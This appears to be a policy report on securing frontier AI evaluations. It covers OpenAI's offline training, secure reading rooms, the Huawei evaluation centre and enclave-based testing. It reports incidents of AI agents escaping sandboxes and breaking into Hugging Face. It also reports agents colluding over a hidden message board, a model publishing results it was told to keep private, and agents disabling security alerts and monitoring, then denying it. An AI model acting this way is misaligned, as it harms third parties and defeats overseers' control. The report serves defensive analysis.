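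These conditions are sensible, but they make outside testing slower and less realistic. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation, which leaves little time for the lengthy sandbox checks Anthropic recommends. Developers would have to give partners access earlier or accept fewer tests. Irregular also argues that some scenarios need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. AISI still sees value in that realism, but now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

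### Are outside sites the weak point?

Anthropic's experience supports the view that outside sites are a weak point, and that developers should isolate them or bring the work in-house. In the spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It later conceded that this effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". When it checked recent internal tests run in its own sandbox tools, it found configuration errors that models had exploited, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Irregular's role also shows the danger of a shared supplier, since faults in its environment exposed four competing developers.

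Developers' own sites have failed too. The Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI's own test environment, where OpenAI's models had to defeat a barrier to get out, whereas the connection at Irregular was already open. Anthropic shared responsibility for what happened at Irregular because it had written the prompts that wrongly ruled out internet access and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. Moving the same tests in-house would not have corrected either mistake.

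Outside testing also produced evidence that the developers lacked. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. AISI found sustained deception of real people in its tests, and within a week of discovering it published the number of runs and the models involved. AISI argues that it exists to find this kind of behaviour. That defence is only partly convincing, because AISI hadn't expected the behaviour and members of the public bore the risk. Even so, the public learned more from AISI's report than from Google, which did not disclose its incidents for almost two months.

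Irregular, unlike AISI, worked for the developers. It timed its report to follow its customers' statements, and the report added little to them. Public scrutiny benefited from AISI's freedom to publish, which a developer's in-house team or a contractor may not have. The incidents are therefore a good reason to isolate test networks and monitor them live, wherever they are, but a much weaker reason to end tests by independent bodies.

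### Escaped models and stolen weights

None of the four developers reported a theft of weights in these incidents. Under Anthropic's conditions, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the partner's site runs only the software that carries out the model's commands. A model that "gets out" of such a test is therefore sending commands to real systems, not copying itself to them. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself out, and the test infrastructure had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems.

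Cutting the test networks off from the internet would have prevented these break-ins, and the developers could have done that without taking away the evaluators' remote access to the models. An air gap around the training cluster mainly protects against weight theft, and it would not have stopped the break-ins because the developers had already made the models available outside the cluster.

A full air gap around the test site would also cut the API connection, so the evaluator would have to hold its own copy of the weights or work at the developer's site. Anthropic's conditions avoid this choice by allowing a single connection, to the model itself. The remaining barrier is software, which a capable model may get through, as the Hugging Face escape showed.

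## OpenAI's offline training

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that already had controls to keep them off the internet. Over the next three months, the company halted frontier training twice and tightened the security of its research network. On 23 October, it announced that its frontier models now train with no live internet access. This is less strict than an air gap, but it took OpenAI months of work, and the models got past the restriction once before the announcement.

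### The July escape

OpenAI runs the code its models write in sandboxes, and for some tasks it turns off the sandbox's internet access. In the first half of 2026, it still let models install software packages from a service on its internal network, which the service downloaded from the internet. AI agents found flaws in the service and used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

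This began during reinforcement learning (RL), a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on the attempts' scores. The first message dates from 12 May and the first unintended internet access from 26 May. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a breakdown of the package service in early July did not know about the message board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and by 8 July agents had found another way through it.

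At that point OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the agents' message board. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They then gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, nearly eight weeks after the first unintended internet access.

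OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It made this estimate after studying the incident closely, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would catch something new.

A day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed another case, in which it had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the model had been told to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly.

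### The August restrictions

OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold.

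The Hugging Face attack was only one reason for OpenAI's new safeguards. The company also had early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's risk policy. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The August measures addressed what had gone wrong in July. OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for code written by models and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. In July, one service had been enough to open a way to the internet, so OpenAI also redesigned its network controls to prevent a single compromised workload or service from doing so by itself.

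OpenAI's form of isolation let its researchers stay where they were, but the company still reported "great cost and delays to frontier research." It did not give a total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the July investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a trained model) being monitored.

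### The September failure

On 20 September a research model reached the internet again. OpenAI had blocked its direct requests to search engines, but a misconfiguration left another path open, which the model used to query a public chatbot. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, which draws on OpenAI's incident report, staff received a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. The model then continued for nearly two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

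In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert was false. By that standard, the response appears to have been about two hours late. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused training of its most capable models for eleven days.

Press accounts disagree on whether the September failure came before or after OpenAI took training offline. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, relaying TechCrunch, presents the offline policy as a result of the failure and the security tests that followed. OpenAI's own statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), says that OpenAI had already removed live internet access and built a substitute when the model found a way "outside of this offline world". On this account, offline training had failed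 once before OpenAI announced it. Frontier training resumed on 1 October with a stronger barrier.

### The offline world

Instead of the internet, the models use a large collection of web pages that OpenAI has copied. The collection has an internal search index and a message board, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet*. Models can still practise searching, browsing and using applications, because OpenAI gives them web browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments that work inside the collection.

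OpenAI confines each agent within a boundary that contains only the resources the agent may use. The surrounding infrastructure must hold that boundary even against "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", as EdexLive quotes the company. This standard is stricter than one that assumes the model will cooperate, and the behavior of the July agents had shown why OpenAI needed it.

Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. In July, agents working on unrelated tasks had pooled their discoveries and passed instructions to one another, and some dropped their objections to an attack after another agent told them to go ahead. OpenAI still allows some collaboration because it sells products in which several agents share a task.

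The last element is continuous red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own systems to find their faults. During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of agents, running on its most cyber-capable models, to attack its new defences. Clubic reports that the agents had the infrastructure's source code and used hundreds of billions of tokens. OpenAI now runs such a campaign before each frontier training run, and the results go into its safety cases, the arguments it uses to decide whether training can proceed securely.

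The red team still found weaknesses, which OpenAI says it used to strengthen its defences. The company's overall claim, as quoted by ETV Bharat, is that its agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that a monitor would notice. A monitor noticed the September escape, but the model still had hours to act.

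### Compared with an air gap

| | OpenAI's offline training | Full air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access | Researchers run experiments remotely | Researchers work on site |
| Software updates | Can arrive over the company's network | Staff inspect each update and carry it in |
| Data import | Copied web pages, which OpenAI can refresh over its network | Staff carry in every new dataset and task |
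| Inference | Internal use continues under monitoring; released models run online | Only inside the gap, unless the developer copies the model out |
| Theft by intruders | A stolen staff login remains a possible way in | A thief needs an insider, physical entry or tampered equipment |
| Outside assessors | Remote testing can continue | Assessors travel, send in packaged tests or use a copy outside |

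The package service that failed in July existed because research code depends on outside software. Behind an air gap, the service would have had no internet connection, so the agents could not have escaped through it. But an air gap also slows security fixes, including fixes to the sandbox. While a fix waits for inspection, a model might use a known flaw to break out of its sandbox and into the rest of the cluster. It would have no internet access, but it could still tamper with other experiments or their records.

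OpenAI has already done much of the data preparation that an air gap would require. It could carry its copy of the web in on drives and replace it periodically. New training tasks would be harder to import. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, quoted by UNN, wrote that thousands of researchers constantly create, modify and test the environments in which models train. Each change would have to cross the air gap unless the researchers worked on the isolated side.

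The rule OpenAI announced in October covers training, but the company's internal use of frontier models is a separate risk. Clubic reported that in early October, during internal programming work, one agent turned off alerts to the security team and another removed its own monitoring module, then denied it. OpenAI said both had treated ordinary coding instructions as permission. An air gap around the training cluster would cover internal use only if OpenAI also confined that use to the isolated site, and employees elsewhere would then lose their most capable coding tools.

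Offline training helps indirectly against thieves. The July agents reached stored credentials and took administrator control of a cluster, which a human intruder would also want to do. Controls that stop one compromised workload from reaching the rest of the network therefore hinder both, though a thief with a researcher's login can bypass some of them. An air gap would remove remote logins but would do less to stop people on site. Transformer describes a malicious insider who manipulates a well-behaved model into handing over its weights. If the model were air-gapped, that insider would still have to get the files out of the building.

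The difference matters a lot to outside assessors because they can continue testing remotely under OpenAI's rule. After the rule took effect, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, who will have access to checkpoints.

The case is harder when an assessor supplies the tools. If the model acts through software on the assessor's computers, its actions take place outside OpenAI's offline world, and OpenAI has to trust the assessor's sandbox, as it trusted those of its outside testing partners. OpenAI could instead ask the assessor to work inside the offline world, but the assessor would then depend on an environment OpenAI had built and might struggle to find out what was missing from it.

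### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it gave no date and, as Campbell notes, did not describe those safeguards. It is also unclear how well models trained on a copy of the web will perform compared with models trained on the live web. OpenAI acknowledges that live access is useful for teaching web skills.

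Press coverage of the announcement also does not explain how software and data now enter the training environment, or how OpenAI protects its researchers' remote connections. OpenAI has good reason to keep some of this secret, since describing the entry points would help an attacker. But outsiders need this information to judge how well the weights are protected, and the red-team results do not provide it. The reported campaign tested whether a model could get out, and OpenAI has published no comparable result on whether a person with a stolen login could break in.

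### The cost of moving people

Most of the extra burden of an air gap would come from researchers' need for access. Speaking to *Fortune* in October 2026, Steven Adler objected for this reason to placing research teams at data centres in Iowa or elsewhere. Adler, a co-founder of Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI, particularly doubted that the burden would be justified for a company that did this alone, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) also reports.

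Adler's argument is about a company acting alone, so it is stronger against a voluntary air gap than against one that governments required of every frontier developer. A company that isolated its clusters while its rivals did not would fall behind them, and some of its researchers would probably leave for jobs that did not require moving to Iowa. If every developer had to isolate its clusters, much of that disadvantage would disappear, though the expense and the slower research would remain.

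It also assumes that the isolated network ends at the walls of the data centre. A developer could run a dedicated, encrypted line from the cluster to a guarded office in a city and allow no other connection at either end. This would be weaker than an air gap around a single site, because someone could attack the line or the office. However, most researchers would not have to move, and evaluators could work in the same office.

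If developers did move their researchers to the data centres, evaluators would have to follow. A group that tests models from several companies would need people at several remote sites, each with its own clearance procedure. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI would have to spend its four months near a data centre. An established evaluator with enough money might manage that, but most academics with teaching duties could not. A one-week test before a release would hardly justify the travel.

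One advantage of Adler's scenario for outside evaluators is that the people who trained the model would be in the same building, and evaluators learn a great deal by asking them why it behaves as it does. The worst arrangement for evaluators would be to keep only the weights at an isolated site while the researchers worked elsewhere on other models, because nobody at the site could explain the model's behavior.

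### Which tests need the live internet

OpenAI says training and "most evaluation" do not require the internet. This is consistent with Adler's claim, which was about what the staff need. If OpenAI is right, the models' need for the internet is no longer a serious obstacle to an air gap, and the remaining obstacle is giving people access.

The claim is plausible for most tests. ExploitGym did not require the live internet, and neither do tests of mathematics, coding or knowledge of dangerous biology, where the evaluator can supply everything the model needs. OpenAI does not appear to have said which evaluations are the exceptions. They may include tests of its own agents, such as Dots, which browse websites and use applications for customers. A stored page cannot show how an agent copes when a real site changes its layout, requires a login or contains new text written to mislead it. Evaluators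 can simulate some of these problems, but only the ones they anticipate.

Some cyber tests are another likely exception because, as Irregular and UK AISI have said, real attackers use the internet. OpenAI's rule seems to allow such tests. It requires the company to always be able to prevent "unauthorized, arbitrary access to the live internet", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. A supervised connection to a few approved sites would be neither unauthorised nor arbitrary.

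A copied web may also affect the results of tests that do run offline, because a model could infer from missing pages and old dates that it is in a test and behave differently. More speculatively, a model that has seen only copied websites in training might learn to assume that any website is a copy. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did most of its damage while insisting that real systems were simulated. Nobody has reported such an effect from OpenAI's offline world, but a few closely supervised tests on live systems before release would be a sensible way to look for it.

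Anthropic made a similar change about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Reports differ on its scope. Clubic writes that Anthropic cut internet access for all its internal evaluations, InfoCom describes limits on Anthropic's newest models, and Punto Informatico describes the change as offline training like OpenAI's. If Clubic is right, Anthropic cut access for evaluations, where OpenAI has left itself exceptions. Anthropic's August conditions for outside partners allow internet access in some tests. Unless Anthropic has since changed them, outside testers may be able to run tests with internet access that its own staff cannot.

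## Testing in a secure reading room

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, researchers at Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, propose letting auditors work directly with a model's weights, but only in a secure reading room. This is a guarded room where visitors may examine sensitive material but cannot carry devices or copies in or out. The nuclear, aerospace and intelligence industries already use such rooms, which intelligence agencies call SCIFs, short for sensitive compartmented information facilities.

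Two leaks prompted the proposal. In the first, which Hurel and colleagues also cite, the weights of LLaMA appeared on the message board 4chan a week after Meta announced the model. In the second, the French company Mistral had shared a 70-billion-parameter model with a few other companies, and in January 2024 an employee of one of them leaked it. Neither leak came from an audit, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Mistral's partners had the model to develop applications. They consider the leaks relevant because an auditor who holds a copy of a model's weights could leak it in the same way.

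The leaks show how soon a model can get out once outsiders hold a copy. A reading room would have been little use to Mistral's partners, who needed the model to build products, but it suits auditors better because they only have to examine the model.

Volkov and colleagues expect developers to respond to leaks by limiting outsiders to an API, perhaps with caps on queries and downloads. They think this would protect the weights, but they consider black-box audits too shallow, as do Casper and colleagues. A reading room would let auditors see everything while making it hard to take anything away. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings at the door. The room blocks sound and electromagnetic signals, staff regularly search it for hidden devices, and armed guards protect it.

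The proposal also includes a less strict option, a locked-down laptop. It has no USB port, printer output or HDMI connection, and its stripped-down operating system only checks the user's identity and opens a secure connection to the developer's research system. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and monitoring software can lock the laptop if the user does something unusual. Evaluators could work from their own offices, but no guard would be there to stop someone filming the screen. The laptop needs a network, so it could work with offline training like OpenAI's but not with a full air gap.

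### The costs left uncounted

Volkov and colleagues say the main drawbacks of a reading room are the expense of building and maintaining it and the inconvenience to auditors. They believe that rooms in AI hubs and universities could easily be cost-effective, and suggest sharing existing SCIFs or setting up temporary ones. They leave the figures to later work, including whether working in a SCIF would cut an auditor's productivity by 20%, by a factor of two or by a factor of ten.

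Whether testing in a secure reading room is practical could depend on how much productivity evaluators lose there. A test that takes 20 business days in an ordinary office would take 25 days if productivity fell by 20%, and 40 days if it fell by half. If productivity fell to a tenth of its normal level, the test would take 200 business days, or about nine months, which is too long for almost any test before a release.

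Computing could be another large expense. If each processor had 100 gigabytes of memory, a one-terabyte model would need ten processors just to hold its weights, and fine-tuning would need many more. Volkov and colleagues hope that reading rooms would open frontier models to academics, and note that the rooms would need their own computing hardware or a link to hardware elsewhere. But an air gap rules out a link from a university to the training cluster. The university would need its own isolated computers and a full copy of the weights, which would give thieves a second site to attack. A room at the developer's data centre would avoid the second copy, but academics would have to travel to it.

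### How much a visitor could copy by hand

Without devices, visitors can take away only what they can write down or remember. Suppose a visitor copies 360 characters a minute, the pace of a fast typist, and never stops. One terabyte is 10^12 bytes, enough for a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. At one character per byte, the copying would take:

10^12 ÷ 360 ≈ 2.8 billion minutes ≈ 5,300 years

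A training recipe of 6,000 characters, about two pages of text, would take 17 minutes to copy. The recipe might list the mix of training data, the order of the training stages and the settings for each stage. An expert could probably memorise the important parts without copying anything.

Protecting the weights depends almost entirely on keeping devices out of the room. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second would copy the terabyte in 17 minutes, as long as it takes to copy the recipe by hand. A hidden camera that captured 30 screens a second, each showing 5,000 characters of data, would need about 77 days. The developer could make filming even harder by providing tools that analyse the weights without displaying them.

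The room therefore protects weights far better than ideas. This is a reasonable priority, because a rival with only the training recipe still has to pay for a training run. But the recipe can save a competitor months of experiments, and the white-box level of access that Charnock and colleagues describe includes dataset contents and full internal reports. To protect its methods, the developer would have to rely on confidentiality agreements, check notes before they leave the room, and show visitors only the documents their test requires. Many tests can be done without the recipe. For example, an evaluator can train a probe on a model's activations without knowing how the developer mixed its data.

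### What has to come into the room

An outside evaluator needs more than the model's weights to run a test. Some of the other materials can already be in the room, but anything brought in from outside could carry an attack.

| What the evaluator needs | How an attacker could exploit it | How the developer could screen it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing beside the model | Tampered hardware could record data or alter results | Use processors already on site; buy any extra ones through the developer's own suppliers; let no storage leave |
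| Test code and the public software it depends on | Hidden code could change the model, its logs or the results | Inspect the source code, rebuild the program inside, and run it in a sandbox on a disposable copy of the weights |
| Reference data, such as test questions, answer keys and other models' scores | A rigged file could take over the program that opens it; fine-tuning examples could plant a backdoor | Convert files to plain text; delete fine-tuned copies after the test |
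| Help from the developer's staff | A visitor could persuade an employee to grant extra access or reveal secrets | Assign named hosts; take requests in writing; require two people to approve any new access |

Test code is probably the hardest of these to screen. An evaluator's own program may be short, but it usually depends on many public software packages, and nobody can read all of them closely in a few days. The developer could keep an inspected library of common packages in the room, so visitors would need to bring in only the code written for their test. The library would need updates, but later visitors could use it too.

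An air gap makes it harder for malicious code to steal a model's weights. On a connected machine, the code could send the weights to an outside server. In the reading room, it would have to hide them in the results that the evaluator may take out. If the developer allows one megabyte of results per visit, smuggling out a terabyte would take a million visits. The air gap does not prevent sabotage, because a program can alter the weights or erase an embarrassing result without contacting anyone. Screening should therefore concentrate on tampering. The best protection is to run the tests on a disposable copy of the model, on machines with no connection to the training cluster, so that damage cannot spread to the original.

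Screening also creates a problem for the evaluator, because the developer's inspectors see the test in advance and the developer could train the model on the questions. The developer could assign the screening to security staff who must not share the test with researchers, but the evaluator would have to trust them to comply. A better safeguard is to fix the version of the model before the test material arrives and then confirm that nobody has changed it.

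### Visits across borders

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer on-site to remote testing of general-purpose AI models. They argue that on-site testing gives full control over access to weights and training data and reduces the risk that someone will copy them.

Tlaie and Farrell's list of threats to remote testing supports this preference. Several of its 12 scenarios depend on a stolen or exposed login or API key, and restricting evaluators to the room would remove those routes to the model. A malicious contractor would remain a threat. Tlaie and Farrell rate this attack as needing the lowest level of organisational capacity on their scale and the highest level of intent, so background checks would still matter.

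Even so, Tlaie and Farrell call on-site testing "currently unfeasible" because of legal and political obstacles between countries. AI has no global authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Governments may see visits by foreign evaluators as an intrusion on their sovereignty and fear that the visitors are spies. Tlaie and Farrell want governments to agree on an international body for AI. Until then, they recommend voluntary on-site visits by foreign evaluators, with deeper access than evaluators usually get now.

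These obstacles apply mainly to compulsory inspections by foreign bodies, where the foreign regulator's rights are in question. They are a much weaker objection to a developer inviting evaluators from its own country, as the paper's support for voluntary visits implies. A government that feared espionage could still restrict voluntary visits by forbidding its companies to let foreigners near the weights.

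### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The UK has more than a decade of experience with a similar arrangement. The Chinese company Huawei supplied much of the equipment in British telephone and broadband networks, and the government wanted to manage the security risk. Under an agreement with the government, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the company's products. Huawei owned the centre, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the government's technical dealings with it. From 2014, an Oversight Board reported on the centre's work, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

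According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre's building needed approval from both British security teams, who judged it secure enough, and Huawei, which accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. Staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. Clearance typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they were cleared. One recruit failed the process in 2018 and had to leave.

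The centre was good at finding faults. In 2018 its staff of about 38 completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. In 2019 it found flaws in fixed-line equipment that forced operators to take "extraordinary action", according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. Huawei fixed the flaws, but the fix added a command that could switch off other protections. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

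The centre still depended on Huawei for the equipment and code it examined. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and raised no major concerns, but found late deliveries. In 2019 Huawei missed the deadline for five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests, and one of the software delays held up a review. In 2020 it was late with six of nine hardware requests, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board concluded that the 2020 delays had not harmed the centre's work. It was more concerned about a contractual matter that had in practice limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine, and it insisted that the NCSC must be free to make that choice.

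The centre also had trouble buying or transferring some test tools and equipment after the United States placed Huawei and its British subsidiary under trade restrictions in 2019. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company to keep it running.

The pandemic gives a rough idea of how much confining work to a secure building can reduce output. Staff could do their core work only on site, and when lockdowns reduced the number of people allowed in, product evaluations fell from 42 in 2019 to 24 in 2020. This drop reflects a partly closed building, so it does not answer the question Volkov and colleagues left open about productivity in a fully staffed room. The HCSEC Oversight Board also reported that productivity rose after the centre moved to new premises in 2018, because staff could test several operators' networks at the same time.

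Evaluators in an AI reading room would have less time to absorb such delays. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine each relevant product at least every two years, so a late delivery was usually tolerable. If an evaluator had 20 business days before a release, a processor that arrived three weeks late would ruin the test. A six-month wait for security clearance would also be too long, unless a group of evaluators had obtained clearance in advance.

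### Did the centre examine the right code?

The centre's greatest difficulty was showing that the code it read was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the form that runs on the equipment. The centre had to build a binary from the source code it held and show that this binary was equivalent to the one Huawei had shipped. The board called this "binary equivalence".

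The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. A delivery team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide all of the code, and appears to have done so from 2017, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board.

The board's first three annual reports nevertheless all concluded that any risks to national security had been mitigated, according to The Independent's *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn*. In 2018 the board reduced this to "limited assurance" because it could not trace the source code examined to the software in use. The secure building, vetted staff and independent auditors were all in place before then, but none of them could make up for this gap.

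The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had the full source code, but Huawei's process for building its software was so disorderly that the centre could not easily repeat it. Some tools could give different results from the same source code, build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and components with the same version number differed significantly. In March 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board still could not be confident that the centre had examined exactly the code used in British networks.

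By the end of 2019 the centre had verified a match for eight product builds, but Huawei had done the work as a special project for the UK, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. The 2021 report also gave a figure of eight builds for 2020, and repeated Huawei's commitment to provide matching code for all official releases of its carrier products sold in the UK from December 2020.

The Strategist's *Huawei*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, argued that much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant to the products in use. It overstated the evidence when it said that the code the centre received did not match what Huawei had deployed, since the board had said only that it could not confirm the match. The 2019 flaws were also real, and operators had to act on them. Operators can check their own equipment for a serious flaw even without a proven match, but finding no flaws means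 little unless the examiners know they looked at the right code.

Even a perfect match between the source code and the binary would not have shown that the code was secure or well made, as the HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out. It would only have shown that the examiners' findings, good or bad, applied to the product.

The public cannot easily tell whether Huawei kept its promise. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* says the government had published no report on the centre for nearly two years after the 2021 one, and cites a *Telegraph* report that a minister had decided to shelve the next report. The work in Banbury continued. The government later replaced the oversight committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

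### Is the model in the room the right one?

Evaluators in a reading room would have the same problem. The developer might show them an old checkpoint, or a version with extra safety training, and later release something else. This could happen by accident if an employee loaded the wrong file, much as Huawei's delivery team sent incomplete code.

Weights are easier to check than source code in one respect, because nobody has to compile them. A computer can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one number in the file changes. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, certain to be identical. Tlaie and Farrell recommend checking hashes or digital signatures before a test, so that nobody can substitute a simpler or sanitised model. A common type of hash has 64 characters, few enough for a visitor to copy by hand. The hash reveals nothing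 useful about the weights, so the developer could safely let the visitor take it out of the room.

A hash cannot show where a file came from. To connect the model in the room to the training run, the developer's system would have to hash every checkpoint when saving it, and the developer would have to send the hashes promptly to someone outside. Tlaie and Farrell suggest recording such information on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Sending the hashes regularly to a regulator or an evaluator would probably work as well and would be simpler. The evaluator could then choose a checkpoint from the list, as the NCSC was meant to choose which Huawei products to examine.

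A determined developer could still supply hashes from a different training run. For stronger evidence, the evaluator could repeat a short stretch of training from one checkpoint, using the recorded data and settings, and compare the result with the next checkpoint on the list. This would be expensive, and the two might not match exactly, because processors working in parallel can round numbers slightly differently each time. The evaluator would have to decide how large a difference to accept. Huawei's inconsistent build tools caused a similar difficulty. The test would also expose much of the training recipe, the kind of secret a reading room protects least well.

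Linking the model in the room to the one people use may be just as hard. Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. They may also train it further after the test, or add new filters and instructions. An evaluator could ask to test the compressed version as well, or to watch the developer compress the version already examined.

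After release, the evaluator could send the same prompts to the public product and compare its answers with those recorded in the room. A model's output is usually partly random, so the comparison would need many prompts, and it might miss a small but important change. Outsiders could not make this comparison for a model that the company uses only in-house, so the evaluator would have to leave the reading room and check the hash on the machines that the company's staff use.

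## Running tests in an isolated enclave

An evaluation enclave is an isolated computing environment that runs an agreed test on a model and releases only agreed results. The evaluator sends in the test, possibly without ever entering the building. Current designs use processors that protect their contents even from the computer's owner. The evaluator can therefore test the model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer.

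The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The computer's owner can switch the enclave off but cannot read its contents.

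As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before passing control to it, and the chip signs the full set of hashes. An evaluator who knows which hashes to expect can then check that the machine is running the agreed software, a process called attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that attestation works only if the chip's secrets never leak and the computer's owner does not collude with the manufacturer.

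### The 2024 trial

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran a trial with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI to find out whether two organisations could agree on a test and run it without showing each other their confidential material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

Both sides used public material in place of their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. UK AISI supplied the evaluation code and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. GPT-2 comes in four sizes, and OpenMined did not say which one it used. The largest has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes each, so any of the four would have fit easily on the trial's single NVIDIA H100 processor.

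Each organisation set up a server for its own material and opened its firewall to the other party and to the enclave, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each also uploaded a mock version of its material, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could then write the test in Python and try it on the mock versions. The researcher submitted the code with rules about what could go in, what could come out and when it could run.

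Staff on both sides read the code and signed their approval. The enclave then received the model and the questions over an encrypted connection, ran the code and sent the result to the researcher who had started the test. After that it shut down and erased whatever remained.

Online services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the certificates proved the enclave had run only the code both sides had approved. Such a certificate does not show that the test was good. It also does not show that the developer loaded the right model, unless the approved code checks the hash of the weights.

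Beers and Toner say the run took under two hours. Trask and colleagues give a more precise figure of 28 minutes and 3 seconds, which includes writing and approving the test with everyone on a call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. Reaching agreement took the rest, about 96%. The total excludes the time needed to set up the servers and get permission inside each organisation. OpenMined had planned to measure how long the permissions took but gave no figure.

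The trial showed that the procedure worked, but neither side had secrets to protect. Anthropic could read UK AISI's code, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would want to hide if the model were commercial. Beers and Toner nevertheless concluded that developers could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. This conclusion was premature because the trial tested only five questions on a small public model.

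Scaling up would take a lot of engineering. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill 25 H100s. Someone would have to schedule work across those processors and decide who pays for them. The timing of messages between them could also reveal information about the model. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes another prototype for running benchmarks in enclaves, noted that protected processors could not yet share a model.

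### A trial with real secrets

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which each side had information to keep secret from the other. Its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model answered unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI ran the MLCommons test. Isaac, Messing and Lum explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that the aim was to keep Google from seeing the prompts, so that they could not end up in a later model's training data.

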